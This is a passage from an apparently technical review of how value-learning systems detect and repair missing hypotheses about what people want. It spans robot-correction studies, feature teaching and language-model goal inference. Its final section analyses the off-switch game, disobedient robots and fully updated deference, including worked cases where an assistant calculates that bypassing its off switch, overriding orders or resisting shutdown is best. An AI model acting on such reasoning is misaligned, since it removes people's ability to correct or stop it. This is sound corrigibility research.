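A user study with 12 participants then tested whether the estimate of β improves learning. In two tasks the robot carried a cup too high above the table, and in two others it held the cup at the wrong angle. In one task of each pair, the robot lacked the feature people were trying to correct. Each participant did all four tasks with both methods, one that treated every push as fully reliable and one that scaled its learning by p. The researchers showed everyone the desired movement beforehand, so the participants were all teaching the same known preference.

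Regret was the difference in feature values between the desired and the actual movement. When the robot could not explain the corrections, estimating β significantly lowered regret (p = 0.001) and made the robot's weights fluctuate less (p = 0.0025). When it could explain them, estimating β made no measurable difference to regret (p = 0.9991), though with so few participants, the study could have missed a small increase.

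Participants noticed less unintended learning with the new method. The paper gives p = 0.0046 for this, although the statistic it reports, F(1, 7) = 9.15, corresponds to about 0.02. They did not find that the robot completed the task better (p = 0.348) or understood it better (p = 0.46). We would expect this, since a robot without the feature for the cup's angle cannot learn to hold the cup upright and can only avoid changing something else by mistake.

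The 2020 paper adds the demonstrations but reports the same correction data and user study as the 2018 paper, so those shared results count only once as evidence. All the experiments used simple movements and a few features.

### Certainty and low confidence at the same time

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by some of the same researchers, shows that a robot's posterior for a goal can be high while its confidence is low. In the study, a person steers a simulated robot arm with a keyboard while the robot guesses the goal and helps. In one test, the arm followed the best path to a goal that was not on the robot's list. The posterior probability of one of the two known goals quickly rose to 1, because that goal explained the path better than the other did. A robot that helped in proportion to this probability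 would have taken full control from the person and steered to the wrong place.

The estimated β (β̂) stayed low for both known goals. Zurek and colleagues set the person's share of control to 1/β̂, or to 100 per cent if β̂ is below one. The person would keep a quarter of the control at β̂ = 4, but kept all of it in this test. The person also kept full control when trying to pour from a cup, a task the robot did not know. A rival method, which helps more as the arm gets closer to the predicted goal, took over in both tests because the right path happened to pass near a known goal.

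Zurek and colleagues use the same kind of warning as Bobu and colleagues. If β̂ is below a threshold for every known goal, the robot concludes that it doesn't know the person's goal and can ask for demonstrations.

### A careless person or a missing value

Low β has more than one possible cause. A person who cares about health but slips 30 per cent of the time would have a 39 per cent chance of making seven or more slips in twenty answers, so the assistant's record of 13 matches would not be unusual. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a missing value from a wrong feedback model. In their fourth case, for example, people lowered the cup gradually for a reason unrelated to a missing feature.

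Repeating some questions can help. If the person's slips are random and happen 35 per cent of the time, they will give the same answer to a repeated question only 54.5 per cent of the time (0.65² + 0.35²), and the probability that they repeat all their answers to ten questions is about 1 in 430. The person who cares about animals gives the same answer every time. People may remember what they said, however, so the assistant should wait a while before repeating a question.

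Consistent answers don't prove that a value is missing, because someone who gives in to temptation in the evening may do so every evening. The assistant needs another kind of evidence, such as the person's own explanation, to tell a missing value from a systematic error.

More detailed feedback models can locate some problems. For example, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) focuses comparisons on the neglected features that Merker and colleagues' earlier method finds. But both methods can find only features already on the robot's list.

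### Errors that the answers cannot reveal

Suppose the healthier meal is also the kinder one in every question. "Health" and a candidate for animal welfare then give every answer the same probability, so no test on those answers can find the error, however many there are. β will be high and predictions for held-out answers will be good. The assistant would need to ask a different question, such as the earlier one in which the vegan burger competes with a healthier and cheaper chicken soup.

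Partial overlap makes detection slow. If the healthier meal is also the kinder one in 65 per cent of the questions, each answer gives an average of 0.227 nats of evidence against "health", the divergence we calculated earlier. If the overlap is 85 per cent, each answer gives only 0.012 nats on average, so the assistant needs nearly 19 times as many answers for the same evidence. At 90 per cent, the expected number of matches is exactly what "health" predicts, so counting matches gives no evidence against it.

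Adding candidates can also hide the fact that none is right, because one of them may fit the answers by accident. Suppose none of an assistant's 1,024 candidates is related to the person's reasons, and each independently matches any given answer half the time. After 20 answers, it is practically certain that at least one candidate has at most six mismatches and passes the check. After 40 answers, when the limit is nine mismatches, the chance that at least one passes is about 29 per cent, and after 100 it is negligible. Real candidates overlap with one another and with people's actual reasons, so these numbers are only a guide.

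Bobu and colleagues consider this the most important limit of their method. In a more expressive hypothesis space, some candidate can often explain a single demonstration well enough for the robot to mistake a missing value for slight noise. They argue that only more feedback from more varied situations can expose the error, since a wrong candidate is less likely to explain all of it. At the extreme, an assistant that allows every possible pattern of answers always has a candidate that perfectly fits what the person has said so far, so its mistakes appear only when it predicts the next answer.

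## Adding hypotheses the learner did not have

After the assistant rejects both "health" and "price" because neither explains the answers, it still doesn't know what the person cares about. It needs a new candidate and, since it has no measure of animal welfare, a new feature to go with it. It also has to decide how probable the new candidate is and how to use the twenty answers it already has, without accepting a candidate that fits them only by chance.

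### A prior for a hypothesis nobody had considered

A learner cannot use Bayes' rule to add a hypothesis to its list. Philosophers call this the *problem of new theories*. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, illustrate it with a food inspector who tests a restaurant's dishes for Salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen follows the rules and a 20 per cent chance if it does not. All five dishes she orders test positive. If she started with even odds, the odds that the kitchen breaks the rules are now 3.2 million (20⁵) to 1. But five positives would be rare even in a kitchen that breaks the rules, so she begins to suspect that her test strips are contaminated, which would make every test positive.

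She does not order any more dishes. The five results are 3,125 times as probable with contaminated strips as with a careless kitchen, so she counts them as evidence for contamination, although she had not thought of it when she collected them. How much they should convince her depends on the prior probability of contamination. If, leaving the results aside, she considers it a thousand times less probable than a careless kitchen, the results make the odds about 3 to 1 in its favour.

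One way to make room for such a prior is to include a *catch-all hypothesis*, the hypothesis that none of the listed ones is right. The philosopher Abner Shimony discussed this idea in 1970. A new hypothesis gets its prior from the catch-all, so the ratios among the old hypotheses stay the same. For example, the assistant's designer could give "health" and "price" 49 per cent each and the catch-all 2 per cent. If somebody later suggests "welfare", the designer could give it 1 per cent from the catch-all.

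John Earman, another philosopher, objected that later theories would receive smaller and smaller shares of the probability. If each new theory takes half of what is left, the tenth gets about 0.002 per cent. The catch-all also makes no predictions. We cannot work out from "the person cares about something else" how likely they are to choose the stew, so we cannot update the catch-all's probability by Bayes' rule.

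Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore leave the catch-all's probability as an unknown symbol in one version of their theory. In another, the learner calculates only how probable each hypothesis is if one of the listed hypotheses is right. When a new hypothesis arrives, the learner gives it a probability p and multiplies all the others by 1 − p. On this reading, the assistant's 99.9998 per cent was the probability that the person cares about health only on the assumption that the answer is either "health" or "price".

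### Hypotheses made to fit old answers

Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) show in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* that a learner that follows Wenmackers and Romeijn's rules for adding hypotheses may fail to converge on the truth even after it has added the true hypothesis. This can happen if the learner never stops adding false hypotheses, each made to fit the data so far.

Suppose "welfare" is among the learner's hypotheses and is correct, but the person makes mistakes in 10 of 100 answers. Under "welfare", the whole series of answers then has a probability of about 1 in 130 trillion. Somebody could add a hypothesis that lists the 100 choices and gives each a probability of one. Even with a prior of one in a billion, it would become the most probable hypothesis. It is useless for predicting the next choice, but when it fails, somebody can propose a longer list that includes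 the new choice.

Sterkenburg and de Heide prevent this by limiting the priors of new hypotheses and cancelling the effect of old evidence. The learner treats a new hypothesis as if it had given past answers the same probability as the learner did at the time. Past answers then don't change the new hypothesis's probability, and only new answers can raise it. This restores a guarantee of convergence, but it wastes good evidence. For example, the food inspector would have to test more dishes before she could blame the strips.

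A penalty for complexity wastes less. Suppose the designer halves a candidate's prior for every bit needed to describe it. A list of 100 two-way choices takes 100 bits, so its prior is about 1 in 10³⁰, and its better fit cannot make up for that. "Welfare" takes only about 10 bits if it is one of a thousand named features. The designer has to fix the names before seeing the answers, because otherwise somebody could give the list a short name too.

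If a designer would have thought of the animal welfare hypothesis without seeing the old answers, they can count those answers in full as evidence about it. If the answers suggested the hypothesis, the assistant should test it on held-out answers.

### Teaching a feature

Neither paper covers how anyone comes up with a new hypothesis. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2021), a person teaches a robot the feature it is missing. For example, a robot arm carries a cup over a laptop, and the person pushes the arm away. If none of the robot's features explains the push, the robot asks for *feature traces*. To give one, the person places the arm where the feature is strongest, here directly above the laptop, and moves it to where the feature no longer matters. They do this several times, from different heights and in different directions.

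A neural network φ then learns to give each position a value between 0 and 1. The method applies the Bradley–Terry formula to values of the feature instead of rewards:

P(s above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / [exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))]

Training adjusts the network to make this loss as small as possible:

L = −Σ ln P(s above s′) − ½ Σ ln[P(s above s′) × P(s′ above s)]

The first sum covers all pairs of positions in the same trace, where s is the earlier one, and is small when the value falls steadily along the trace. The second sum covers pairs of starting points from different traces and pairs of end points from different traces, and is smallest when the values in each pair are equal. Without it, the value might fall from 1 to 0.8 along one trace and from 0.3 to 0 along another. If starting or ending at the extremes is difficult, the person can instead rate how strong the feature is at each end.

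A trace in the experiments contained 39 positions on average, which makes 741 pairs. Ten such traces give 7,410 comparisons, plus 90 between their ends. All 7,500 follow from ten movements, so they are not independent, but people could never answer that many questions one at a time.

The robot adds the new feature to its reward with a weight of zero, so at first the feature has no effect on what the robot does. Unlike a prior of zero, a weight of zero can change, and the robot updates it by going back to the push it could not explain. The push is old evidence for the new feature, but there is little danger that the feature was made to fit the push, because the feature's shape comes from separate data.

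The person in the running example could similarly rank eight dishes from worst to best for animals, which gives 28 comparisons. But the network can only use what the assistant's data record about each dish. If the recipes just list "eggs", no ranking can teach it the difference between caged and free-range hens. The robot had a raw description of 27 numbers, but accidental correlations made it difficult to train on positions and orientations together, so the researchers trained each feature on one or the other. They could choose this further restriction because they knew what each feature was about.

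### Comparison with learning the whole reward

The alternative is *deep inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a neural network learns the whole reward from demonstrations, including any missing features. Bobu and colleagues compared the two methods on three tasks with a real robot arm. In each task, the robot started with one relevant feature and one irrelevant feature, and lacked a second relevant one. The neural network also had access to those two features. Its demonstrations contained more data, averaging 61 positions each.

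The rewards learned with feature traces were closer to the true ones for every amount of data (F(1, 595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001). They also improved steadily as traces were added, while those learned with the other method did not. The researchers also used ten traces or ten demonstrations to plan movements between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions. Feature traces again did better (F(1, 596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001), but by a smaller margin, because a better reward function often led to a similar movement. We calculate from these figures that the choice of method accounted for about 36 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variation in the accuracy of the reward, but only about 2 per cent of the otherwise unexplained variation in the quality of the movements.

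Twelve people then taught three features in a simulator, giving ten traces for each. Their features were far better than random ones and not significantly worse than experts' features (p = 0.096). Rewards built on them were still more accurate than those from deep inverse reinforcement learning, even though that method learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. However, experts supplied the corrections that set the weights. All the participants had a technical background, and the researchers told them which feature to teach. The study therefore does not show whether people can identify and teach what bothers them when they push a robot away. Bobu and colleagues add that people may not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort.

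In a follow-up, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), the learner starts with no features, and the person teaches it features one by one before demonstrating the task. This usually worked better than deep inverse reinforcement learning, but the results were less clear when novices had taught the features in simulation.

Some researchers learn the reward from scratch. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022), a neural network learns to score what the person did higher than slightly altered versions of it. Known features can serve as extra inputs, but the reward does not have to be a weighted sum of them. Mehta and Losey report that this method learned people's tasks more accurately than the methods they compared it with, particularly when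 the task was new or unexpected. Such a learner never has to decide that a feature is missing, but it loses much of the reduction in feedback that a short list of features provides.

### A missing feature or a misplaced one

A robot may fail to explain a correction even though it has the right feature. Suppose it learned to avoid a laptop that always stood in the middle of the table. If the laptop moves to the left and the person pushes the arm away from it, the feature may still respond only to the middle of the table. The robot then concludes that a feature is missing and asks the person to teach it one, and the same thing happens the next time the laptop moves.

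Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the list of features could grow without limit in this way, and that the surplus features could lead to false correlations. The robot would also need more answers to learn the features' weights. If it starts with two features and adds one for each of ten moves, it ends up with twelve and needs roughly six times as many answers for the same accuracy.

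Their test is whether an old feature would explain the push if the laptop were still in its old place. The robot shifts the planned and corrected movements by the distance the laptop has moved, and recalculates its confidence β̂ for each feature. If β̂ is high for one of them, the robot moves that feature to the laptop's new position. If β̂ stays low for all of them, a feature is missing, and the robot asks for feature traces.

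In a simulated example with a laptop and a vase, both features were zero along the planned and corrected movements, so neither could explain the push. After the shift, the laptop feature totaled 20.13 along the planned movement and 18.6 along the corrected one, while the vase feature stayed at zero. Because the push had reduced the laptop feature, the robot moved that feature instead of adding a new one.

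The example shows how the test works but not how often it is right. The test assumes people correct one feature at a time, and it is simplest when the robot knows which object moved. Lourenço and colleagues leave two other cases for later work: errors in the feedback model and features the robot learned badly from too little data.

The assistant could face the same choice with meals. Suppose it learned a "welfare" feature from dishes with chicken and beef, and that feature gives tuna a neutral score. If the person then refuses tuna, the assistant should check whether treating fish like other animals would explain the refusal before it adds a separate dislike of fish.

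### Changing the scene instead of the movement

Even a well-chosen trace can have several explanations. Dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop may also take it away from a cup beside the laptop, and nothing in the movement shows which object mattered. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) therefore lets the person change the scene. The robot repeats the same movement, and the person moves objects until that movement is acceptable. Since the movement stays the same, only the moved objects can explain why it became acceptable.

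They compared the 2021 method with two kinds of network that have more information about objects. The relational model describes the gripper's position relative to each object, so moving the laptop left has the same effect as moving the gripper right. The graph network works out such relations itself.

When the robot had only a laptop to avoid, every method learned the feature from traces of the robot's movement. Only the relational model learned an equally good feature from edits to the scene. The graph networks marked too wide an area as dangerous, and the 2021 method lacked the necessary scene information. When a harmless cup stood next to the laptop, no method could learn from the robot's movements that only the laptop mattered. The relational model came close to the true feature when it learned from edits that moved the laptop away. In a third test, the robot had to avoid the laptop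 only while carrying an open cup. The 2021 method could not distinguish open cups from closed ones, and the graph networks made almost no error with closed cups.

No single network therefore did best throughout. Ngui and colleagues made all the traces themselves, so we don't yet know whether ordinary users' edits would be as informative.

For meals, an edit could replace the caged-hen eggs in an omelette with free-range ones without changing the nutrition or price. If the person then accepts an omelette they had refused, neither health nor price can be the reason.

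### Goals proposed by a language model

If nobody is available to teach a feature, a language model can suggest what the person may want. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) describe the person's wishes as a set of ordinary-language goals that can grow, shrink and change. In their example, a shopper starts with "buy cake ingredients", narrows this to a vanilla cake for 12 people, and later adds "no dairy".

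Their method, GOOD, repeats three steps during the conversation. A language model proposes new sets of goals or revises old ones, including goals the person has only implied. It then removes sets that no longer seem likely or relevant, and ranks the rest. In one version of the ranking, the model compares two sets at a time and decides which is more likely given the conversation. The winner gets two points for a win and the loser two for a loss. If both sets seem equally likely, each gets a win, and if both seem equally unlikely, each gets a loss. With α points for wins and β for losses (not the rationality parameter here), GOOD treats the set's true rate of winning as a Beta distribution:

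mean = α / (α + β), variance = αβ / [(α + β)² (α + β + 1)]

A set with four wins and one loss has α = 8 and β = 2, so its mean is 0.8 and its variance 0.015. GOOD acts on sets with a high mean and a low variance.

These numbers differ from a Bayesian posterior in two ways. Ten times as many comparisons with the same results would reduce the variance to 0.0016, even if the person had said nothing more. The variance therefore measures how consistent the language model's judgements are rather than how much the person has revealed. Also, two unlikely sets both get a loss, so all the sets can score badly at once. This gives GOOD a rough measure of absolute fit, which Bayes' rule lacks.

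Ma and colleagues tested GOOD on grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and two kinds of coding task. They compared it with one system that used the whole conversation and another that used a summary, neither of which kept a list of goals. In each setting, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat both, at a somewhat higher cost per round. This standard is lenient because GOOD had several configurations. The researchers used language models to simulate the users and judge the results, although in a small check the models' scores correlated well with people's (0.99 for shopping and 0.85 for the robot).

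BALI, a method from *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), also learns from what the person does. A robot helps someone cook after hearing a vague wish, such as "something sweet and healthy". At each step, a language model updates a list of possible dishes and scores how well each fits the wish and the person's actions. The robot then plans a few steps ahead and takes the action that best supports the likely dishes.

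The robot asks a question if its uncertainty is high enough to justify an interruption:

H(goals) > C(t) × log(number of goals)

Here H is the uncertainty about the goal, and C(t) is the penalty for interrupting, which falls as more time passes since the last question. For example, if four dishes have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the uncertainty is 1.36 bits out of a possible 2, or 0.68 of the maximum, so the robot asks a question when C(t) is below 0.68. It picks the question with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty.

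Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated trials with 30 recipes. The robot had no recipes in the open condition and the full list in the closed condition. The table gives the average number of unnecessary steps and the percentage of time steps at which the robot's first guess was right. Where the researchers tested two language models, the table gives results for the smaller one.

| Method | Open: extra steps | Open: first guess right | Closed: extra steps | Closed: first guess right |
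|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 13.09 | 56.4% | 6.20 | 53.5% |
| GOOD | 13.44 | 56.7% | 4.98 | 49.1% |
| BALI without questions | 4.90 | 57.5% | 1.92 | 62.5% |
| BALI with questions | 4.10 | 75.2% | 1.64 | 64.0% |

With a larger language model, BALI reduced the extra steps in the open condition to 3.12 and asked roughly two questions per trial. The comparison puts GOOD at a disadvantage because it learns from conversation, and the simulated cooks revealed much of their goal through their actions. The cooks never made a mistake or changed their minds. The only tests with real people were three demonstrations with members of the research group.

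### What the language model does not propose

An open-ended list still contains only the hypotheses the language model generates. Ma and colleagues tested this limit on 30 multiple-choice questions. When the list of 20 candidates included rewordings of the correct answer, GOOD's pairwise ranking chose one of them every time. When the language model generated the candidates, accuracy fell to 33.3 per cent. Simpler ranking methods reached between 26.7 and 34.4 per cent on generated candidates, so pairwise ranking hardly helped. The main problem seems to be that the right answer was often missing from the list, although generated answers may also be harder to rank. The questions were not about what people want, so the figures may differ for values.

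The cooking results point the same way, since every method in the table took fewer than half as many extra steps when it had the full list of recipes. But when BALI could ask questions, its first guess was right less often with the list, perhaps because a loosely worded goal can match a recipe more easily.

The learner is therefore now limited to the values the language model proposes, instead of those the designer listed. This is an improvement for common values, such as a wish to avoid meat. If the model has a 30 per cent chance of proposing a value in each round, and the rounds are independent, it will miss that value in all ten of ten rounds only 2.8 per cent of the time. The chance may be far lower for a rarer value, such as a wish to avoid one brand because the company dismissed the person's sister. If it is 1 in 1,000, the model will miss the value in all ten rounds 99 per cent of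 the time.

BALI's rule for asking questions does not solve this, because it measures uncertainty only among the goals on the list. If one wrong goal scores far above the others, uncertainty is low and the robot does not ask. But the goals are in plain language, so the person can read them and say what is missing. That may be the greatest advantage of such lists, although neither paper tested it.

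### Questions that decide between "health" and "welfare"

Suppose the person tells the assistant that they care about animals, and "welfare" enters with the 1 per cent taken from the catch-all. "Welfare" predicts all 20 of the earlier choices and "health" only 13. If the old answers count in full, the odds are

(0.01 / 0.49) × 9⁷ ≈ 98,000

to 1 in favour of "welfare". Under Sterkenburg and de Heide's rule, they remain 98 to 1 in favour of "health", and "welfare" needs three new answers that support it to take the lead (9³ / 98 ≈ 7.4). In questions like the old ones, the kinder meal is the less healthy one only 35 per cent of the time, so this would take about nine questions on average.

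Asking the person to choose between a vegan burger and a healthier, cheaper chicken soup works much faster. Both old hypotheses predict the soup, but "welfare" predicts the burger, so three such questions are enough if the person makes no mistakes.

But the assistant might not ask them. While "welfare" has a probability of only 1 per cent, the expected information gain from the burger question is about 0.025 bits. If the assistant asks only questions with an expected gain above 0.1 bits, as in the earlier example, it won't ask this one until the probability of "welfare" reaches about 4 per cent. A very low prior on a new hypothesis can therefore prevent the learner from collecting the evidence that would change it. After a misfit, the learner should set aside a few questions to test the new candidate, whatever their expected gain.

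"Welfare" may also have rivals that nobody has proposed. If the kinder meal was meatless in all twenty questions, "no meat" fits the answers equally well, and both predict the burger. The two omelettes can separate them, because "welfare" gives the free-range one a probability of 0.9 and "no meat" gives it 0.5. Each choice of the free-range omelette therefore multiplies the odds for "welfare" by only 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. Starting from even odds, it takes eight such answers to reach 100 to 1, whereas the burger question takes three to favor "welfare" over "health" by that much.

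### Keeping expansion affordable

Each new feature requires feedback to teach it and more feedback to learn its weight. In the 2021 user study, teaching three features took each person 30 traces. A learner can need less feedback if it adds features only after a misfit and first checks whether it can repair an old feature. It can also drop features whose weights stay near zero, much as GOOD removes unlikely goals.

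A complexity penalty has a similar effect on candidates. If a new candidate carries a 10-bit penalty, it has to explain the answers at least 10 bits better than the current favourite does. Each answer that "welfare" predicts and "health" does not adds log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits in favour of "welfare", so four such answers outweigh the penalty.

Expanding only after a misfit will sometimes add an unnecessary feature. Even if "health" were correct, the earlier check would reject it in about 1 in 420 batches of twenty answers, so the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 batches is 11 per cent. The person then spends time teaching a feature that ends up with a weight near zero. But if the check misses a real misfit, the assistant keeps ordering the wrong meals. When teaching a feature takes only a few minutes, it makes sense to set the threshold so that the assistant errs toward asking too often.

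## What a wrongly certain system does with human correction

If the assistant's checks fail to detect a misfit, the person can still cancel its orders or switch it off, provided the assistant lets them. An assistant built to do what people value has a reason to accept a correction only if it calculates that the person will be better off as a result. It bases this calculation on the hypotheses it already has about what the person values, so if the right one is missing, it may have no reason to accept the correction.

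### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse a robot with a plan that is worth U to a person. The robot does not know U, only how probable its different values are. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the off switch. It can announce the plan and wait, so that the person either allows it or switches the robot off. Or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Compared with the better of the other two options, waiting gains

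E[π(U) U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs and π(U) is the probability that the person allows a plan worth U. If the person never makes mistakes, this gain cannot be negative, because waiting stops the bad plans and none of the good ones.

Suppose the assistant plans a week of bean stews, which are healthy but expensive. The plan is worth 10 points if the person cares about health and −10 if they care about price. If the assistant considers both equally likely, acting at once is worth 0 on average. Waiting for the person's decision is worth 5 on average, since half the time they allow a plan worth 10 and otherwise they cancel it, which is worth 0. The table shows how the gain from waiting changes as the assistant becomes more certain of "health".

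| Odds for "health" | Chance that the plan is bad | Gain from waiting if the person never errs | Gain if the person errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 5 | 4 |
| 9 to 1 | 10% | 1 | 0 |
| 81 to 1 | 1.2% | 0.12 | −0.88 |
| 531,441 to 1 | 0.0002% | 0.00002 | −1.00 |

In the last column, the gain is 10 times the difference between the chance that the plan is bad and the chance that the person errs. A cancellation is evidence like any other answer, so it shifts the odds by a factor of nine and cannot change the decision once the odds are above 9 to 1. After just two answers in favour of "health", the assistant would therefore calculate that bypassing the switch leaves the person better off.

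Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from waiting = σ² × s − |μ| × c

Here s is the average rate at which the chance of approval rises with the value of the plan, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot learns, σ² shrinks and the first term disappears. The second term remains if the person sometimes overrules a good plan. A completely certain robot gains nothing by waiting, even if the person is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that a robot must be uncertain to keep its off switch when people are only boundedly rational.

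A robot is sometimes right to bypass its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. A designer also cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that ignores good evidence is less useful. In their simulations, the robot was most valuable when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified.

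All of this assumes the robot's beliefs about U are sound. Suppose the assistant plans a week of chicken soup that is both healthier and cheaper than the alternatives. The plan is worth 10 points under both "health" and "price", so the assistant is certain the plan is good, even if it has no idea which of the two is right. If it assumes that people err 10 per cent of the time, it calculates that waiting would lose 1 point on average. For the person who cares about animals, however, the plan is worth −10. They would cancel it nine times out of ten, so bypassing the switch leaves them 9 points worse off on average.

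### Obedience and the gain from autonomy

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that learns values from orders it may disobey. In each round of the paper's supervision game, a person orders an action, and the robot carries out that action or a different one. The reward is a weighted sum of features. Only the person knows the weights, but they sometimes give a poor order. In the simplified version that the paper analyses, the robot's action in one round does not affect the next.

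They measure the robot's *obedience*, which is the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage*, which is the average reward it gains by choosing for itself instead of always obeying. Suppose a person who cares about health orders the wrong dish one time in ten, and each wrong dish lowers the reward by 10 points. A robot that knew this person's values perfectly would follow nine orders in ten, and its autonomy advantage would be 1 point per order.

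With a correct model, the best robot acts on the average of its posterior over the weights. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot's autonomy advantage is never negative. The robot always obeys only if the person never makes mistakes. Otherwise, its obedience falls as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best. The less rational the person is, the larger the eventual advantage, but the longer the robot takes to reach it, because the orders provide less information about the weights.

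Milli and colleagues also study a simpler *maximum-likelihood* learner, which uses no prior and picks the weights that make the orders most probable. One advantage is that it follows the first order it receives if any weights would make that order the best one, so at the start it is at least as obedient as any other robot that acts on an estimate of the weights. Another is that being wrong about how often people make mistakes doesn't change how it acts, because that error only rescales its weights.

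### Missing and surplus features

Each round of the simulations offered 10 actions described by 10 features. The researchers drew the weights and feature values at random from normal distributions and set β to 2. In both papers, β is the inverse of the rationality parameter defined earlier, so a high β means that people choose more randomly, and a β of 2 corresponds to a rationality parameter of 0.5.

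When the maximum-likelihood robot lacked some of the features, it obeyed less than it would have with the correct model. Its autonomy advantage could be negative, meaning that it would have done better by always obeying. The robot obeyed more than with the correct model when it had surplus features, but it still gained from autonomy. It eventually reached the largest possible advantage because it could learn to give the surplus features no weight. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

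A robot with too few features disobeys some orders because no weighting of those features makes the ordered action the best one. Suppose a robot scores meals only on health and price, and a person can have a burger, a vegan curry or a chicken soup. If the curry lies exactly halfway between the other two on both features, one of them will score at least as high as the curry whatever the weights. When the person orders the curry for the sake of animals, the robot will treat the order as a mistake and serve something else. With one feature and ten actions, only the actions with the highest and lowest values can be best, so the robot would reject orders for any of the other eight.

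The harm can continue after the first few orders. In the twenty choices that convinced the assistant of "health", the kinder meal was the less healthy one 35 per cent of the time. If the person's orders involved similar choices, the assistant would override 35 per cent of the orders, and each override would be wrong.

### A test with ten orders

Milli and colleagues use the maximum-likelihood learner's behaviour on first orders to detect missing features. The robot obeys for the first ten rounds. For each order, it estimates the weights from that order alone, as if it were the first, and checks whether it would have obeyed. With enough features, it should have obeyed nearly every order. If the proportion it would have obeyed falls below a threshold close to one, the robot concludes that features are missing and keeps obeying. Otherwise it begins to act on the weights learned from all the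 orders.

In the simulations, a robot with this test outperformed the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing and matched it when none were. The test does not work for a learner with a prior, because such a learner may reject a first order even when it has all the right features. For example, an assistant that starts with odds of 81 to 1 for "health" would still favour "health" after a first order for a cheap, unhealthy dish. It would disagree with the order because of its prior, so the disagreement would not indicate a missing feature.

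The test can miss small gaps. We calculate that in the simulated set-up, nine features are enough to make any of the ten actions best under some weights, so a robot that lacks just one feature would pass. The test also finds nothing if people only choose between two dishes with different features, because some weights, possibly negative, always favour the dish they chose. Conversely, with many actions and few features, people's ordinary mistakes will include orders that no weights can explain, which will cause false alarms.

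### When the error is in the reward function

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers programming errors. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a person and a robot share a reward function that only the person knows. Carey's robot knows the reward function except for one parameter θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ and a safe one is worth 1. In 10 per cent of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, so the robot uses 2 + 52θ instead.

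The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both more than the safe one. It therefore takes the risky action whatever the person orders and whatever it believes about θ. When θ is 1, which happens in 5 per cent of cases, the real result is −50. These cases lower the robot's average score by 2.5 points, more than all the others can add, since no outcome is actually worth more than 2.

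Adding a shutdown command does not help. Under the faulty robot's reward function, shutting down is worse for both values of θ, so the command gives it no information that would change its decision. Carey then *hard-codes* the response, so that the robot shuts down on command whatever it calculates. The person can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. This strategy earns 1 point in the 90 per cent of cases without the error and 0 in the rest, or 0.9 on average.

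This solution fails if the robot can reach its goal without the person having a chance to give the command. Carey tries two repairs. The first gives the robot a large reward for shutting down, but the robot then shuts down even when it works properly, so it achieves nothing. The second gives the robot as much reward for shutting down as it would expect from continuing. The robot then leaves the shutdown mechanism alone if avoiding it would slightly reduce its reward, but not if avoiding it would slightly increase its reward, for example because the robot can use the mechanism's parts for something else.

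Carey also objects to Milli and colleagues' test. Suppose the assistant records free-range and caged-hen omelettes as the same dish. The person orders the free-range one in all ten trial rounds, and the assistant's model correctly predicts "omelette" each time. The assistant passes the test and then serves the caged-hen omelette from then on. A robot that confused shutting down with another action in the same way could ignore shutdown orders permanently.

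These examples prove that a value learner can lose its reason to accept correction. They do not show how often this would happen, because Carey chose the 10 per cent error rate and the 50-point loss to make the outcome negative.

### Fully updated deference

A system may also resist correction while it is still uncertain. In the off-switch game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs to know, and then decide. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes this the basis of a general objection, which he calls the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the objection and reports an exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell,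 who helped develop the off-switch game.

Suppose the assistant gives "health" and "price" even odds when the person decides to switch it off. The right menu is worth 10 points and the wrong one 0, while the person would get 7 by planning their own meals. If the assistant had to choose a menu now, it would expect 5 points, so letting the person switch it off would be better. But if it stays on and keeps asking questions, it expects to find the right menu and get nearly 10, so it has a reason to resist. If "health" or "price" is right, staying on is also best for the person. If the person instead cares about animals, the assistant might settle on a menu that it expects to be worth 10 points but that is worth only 2 to them.

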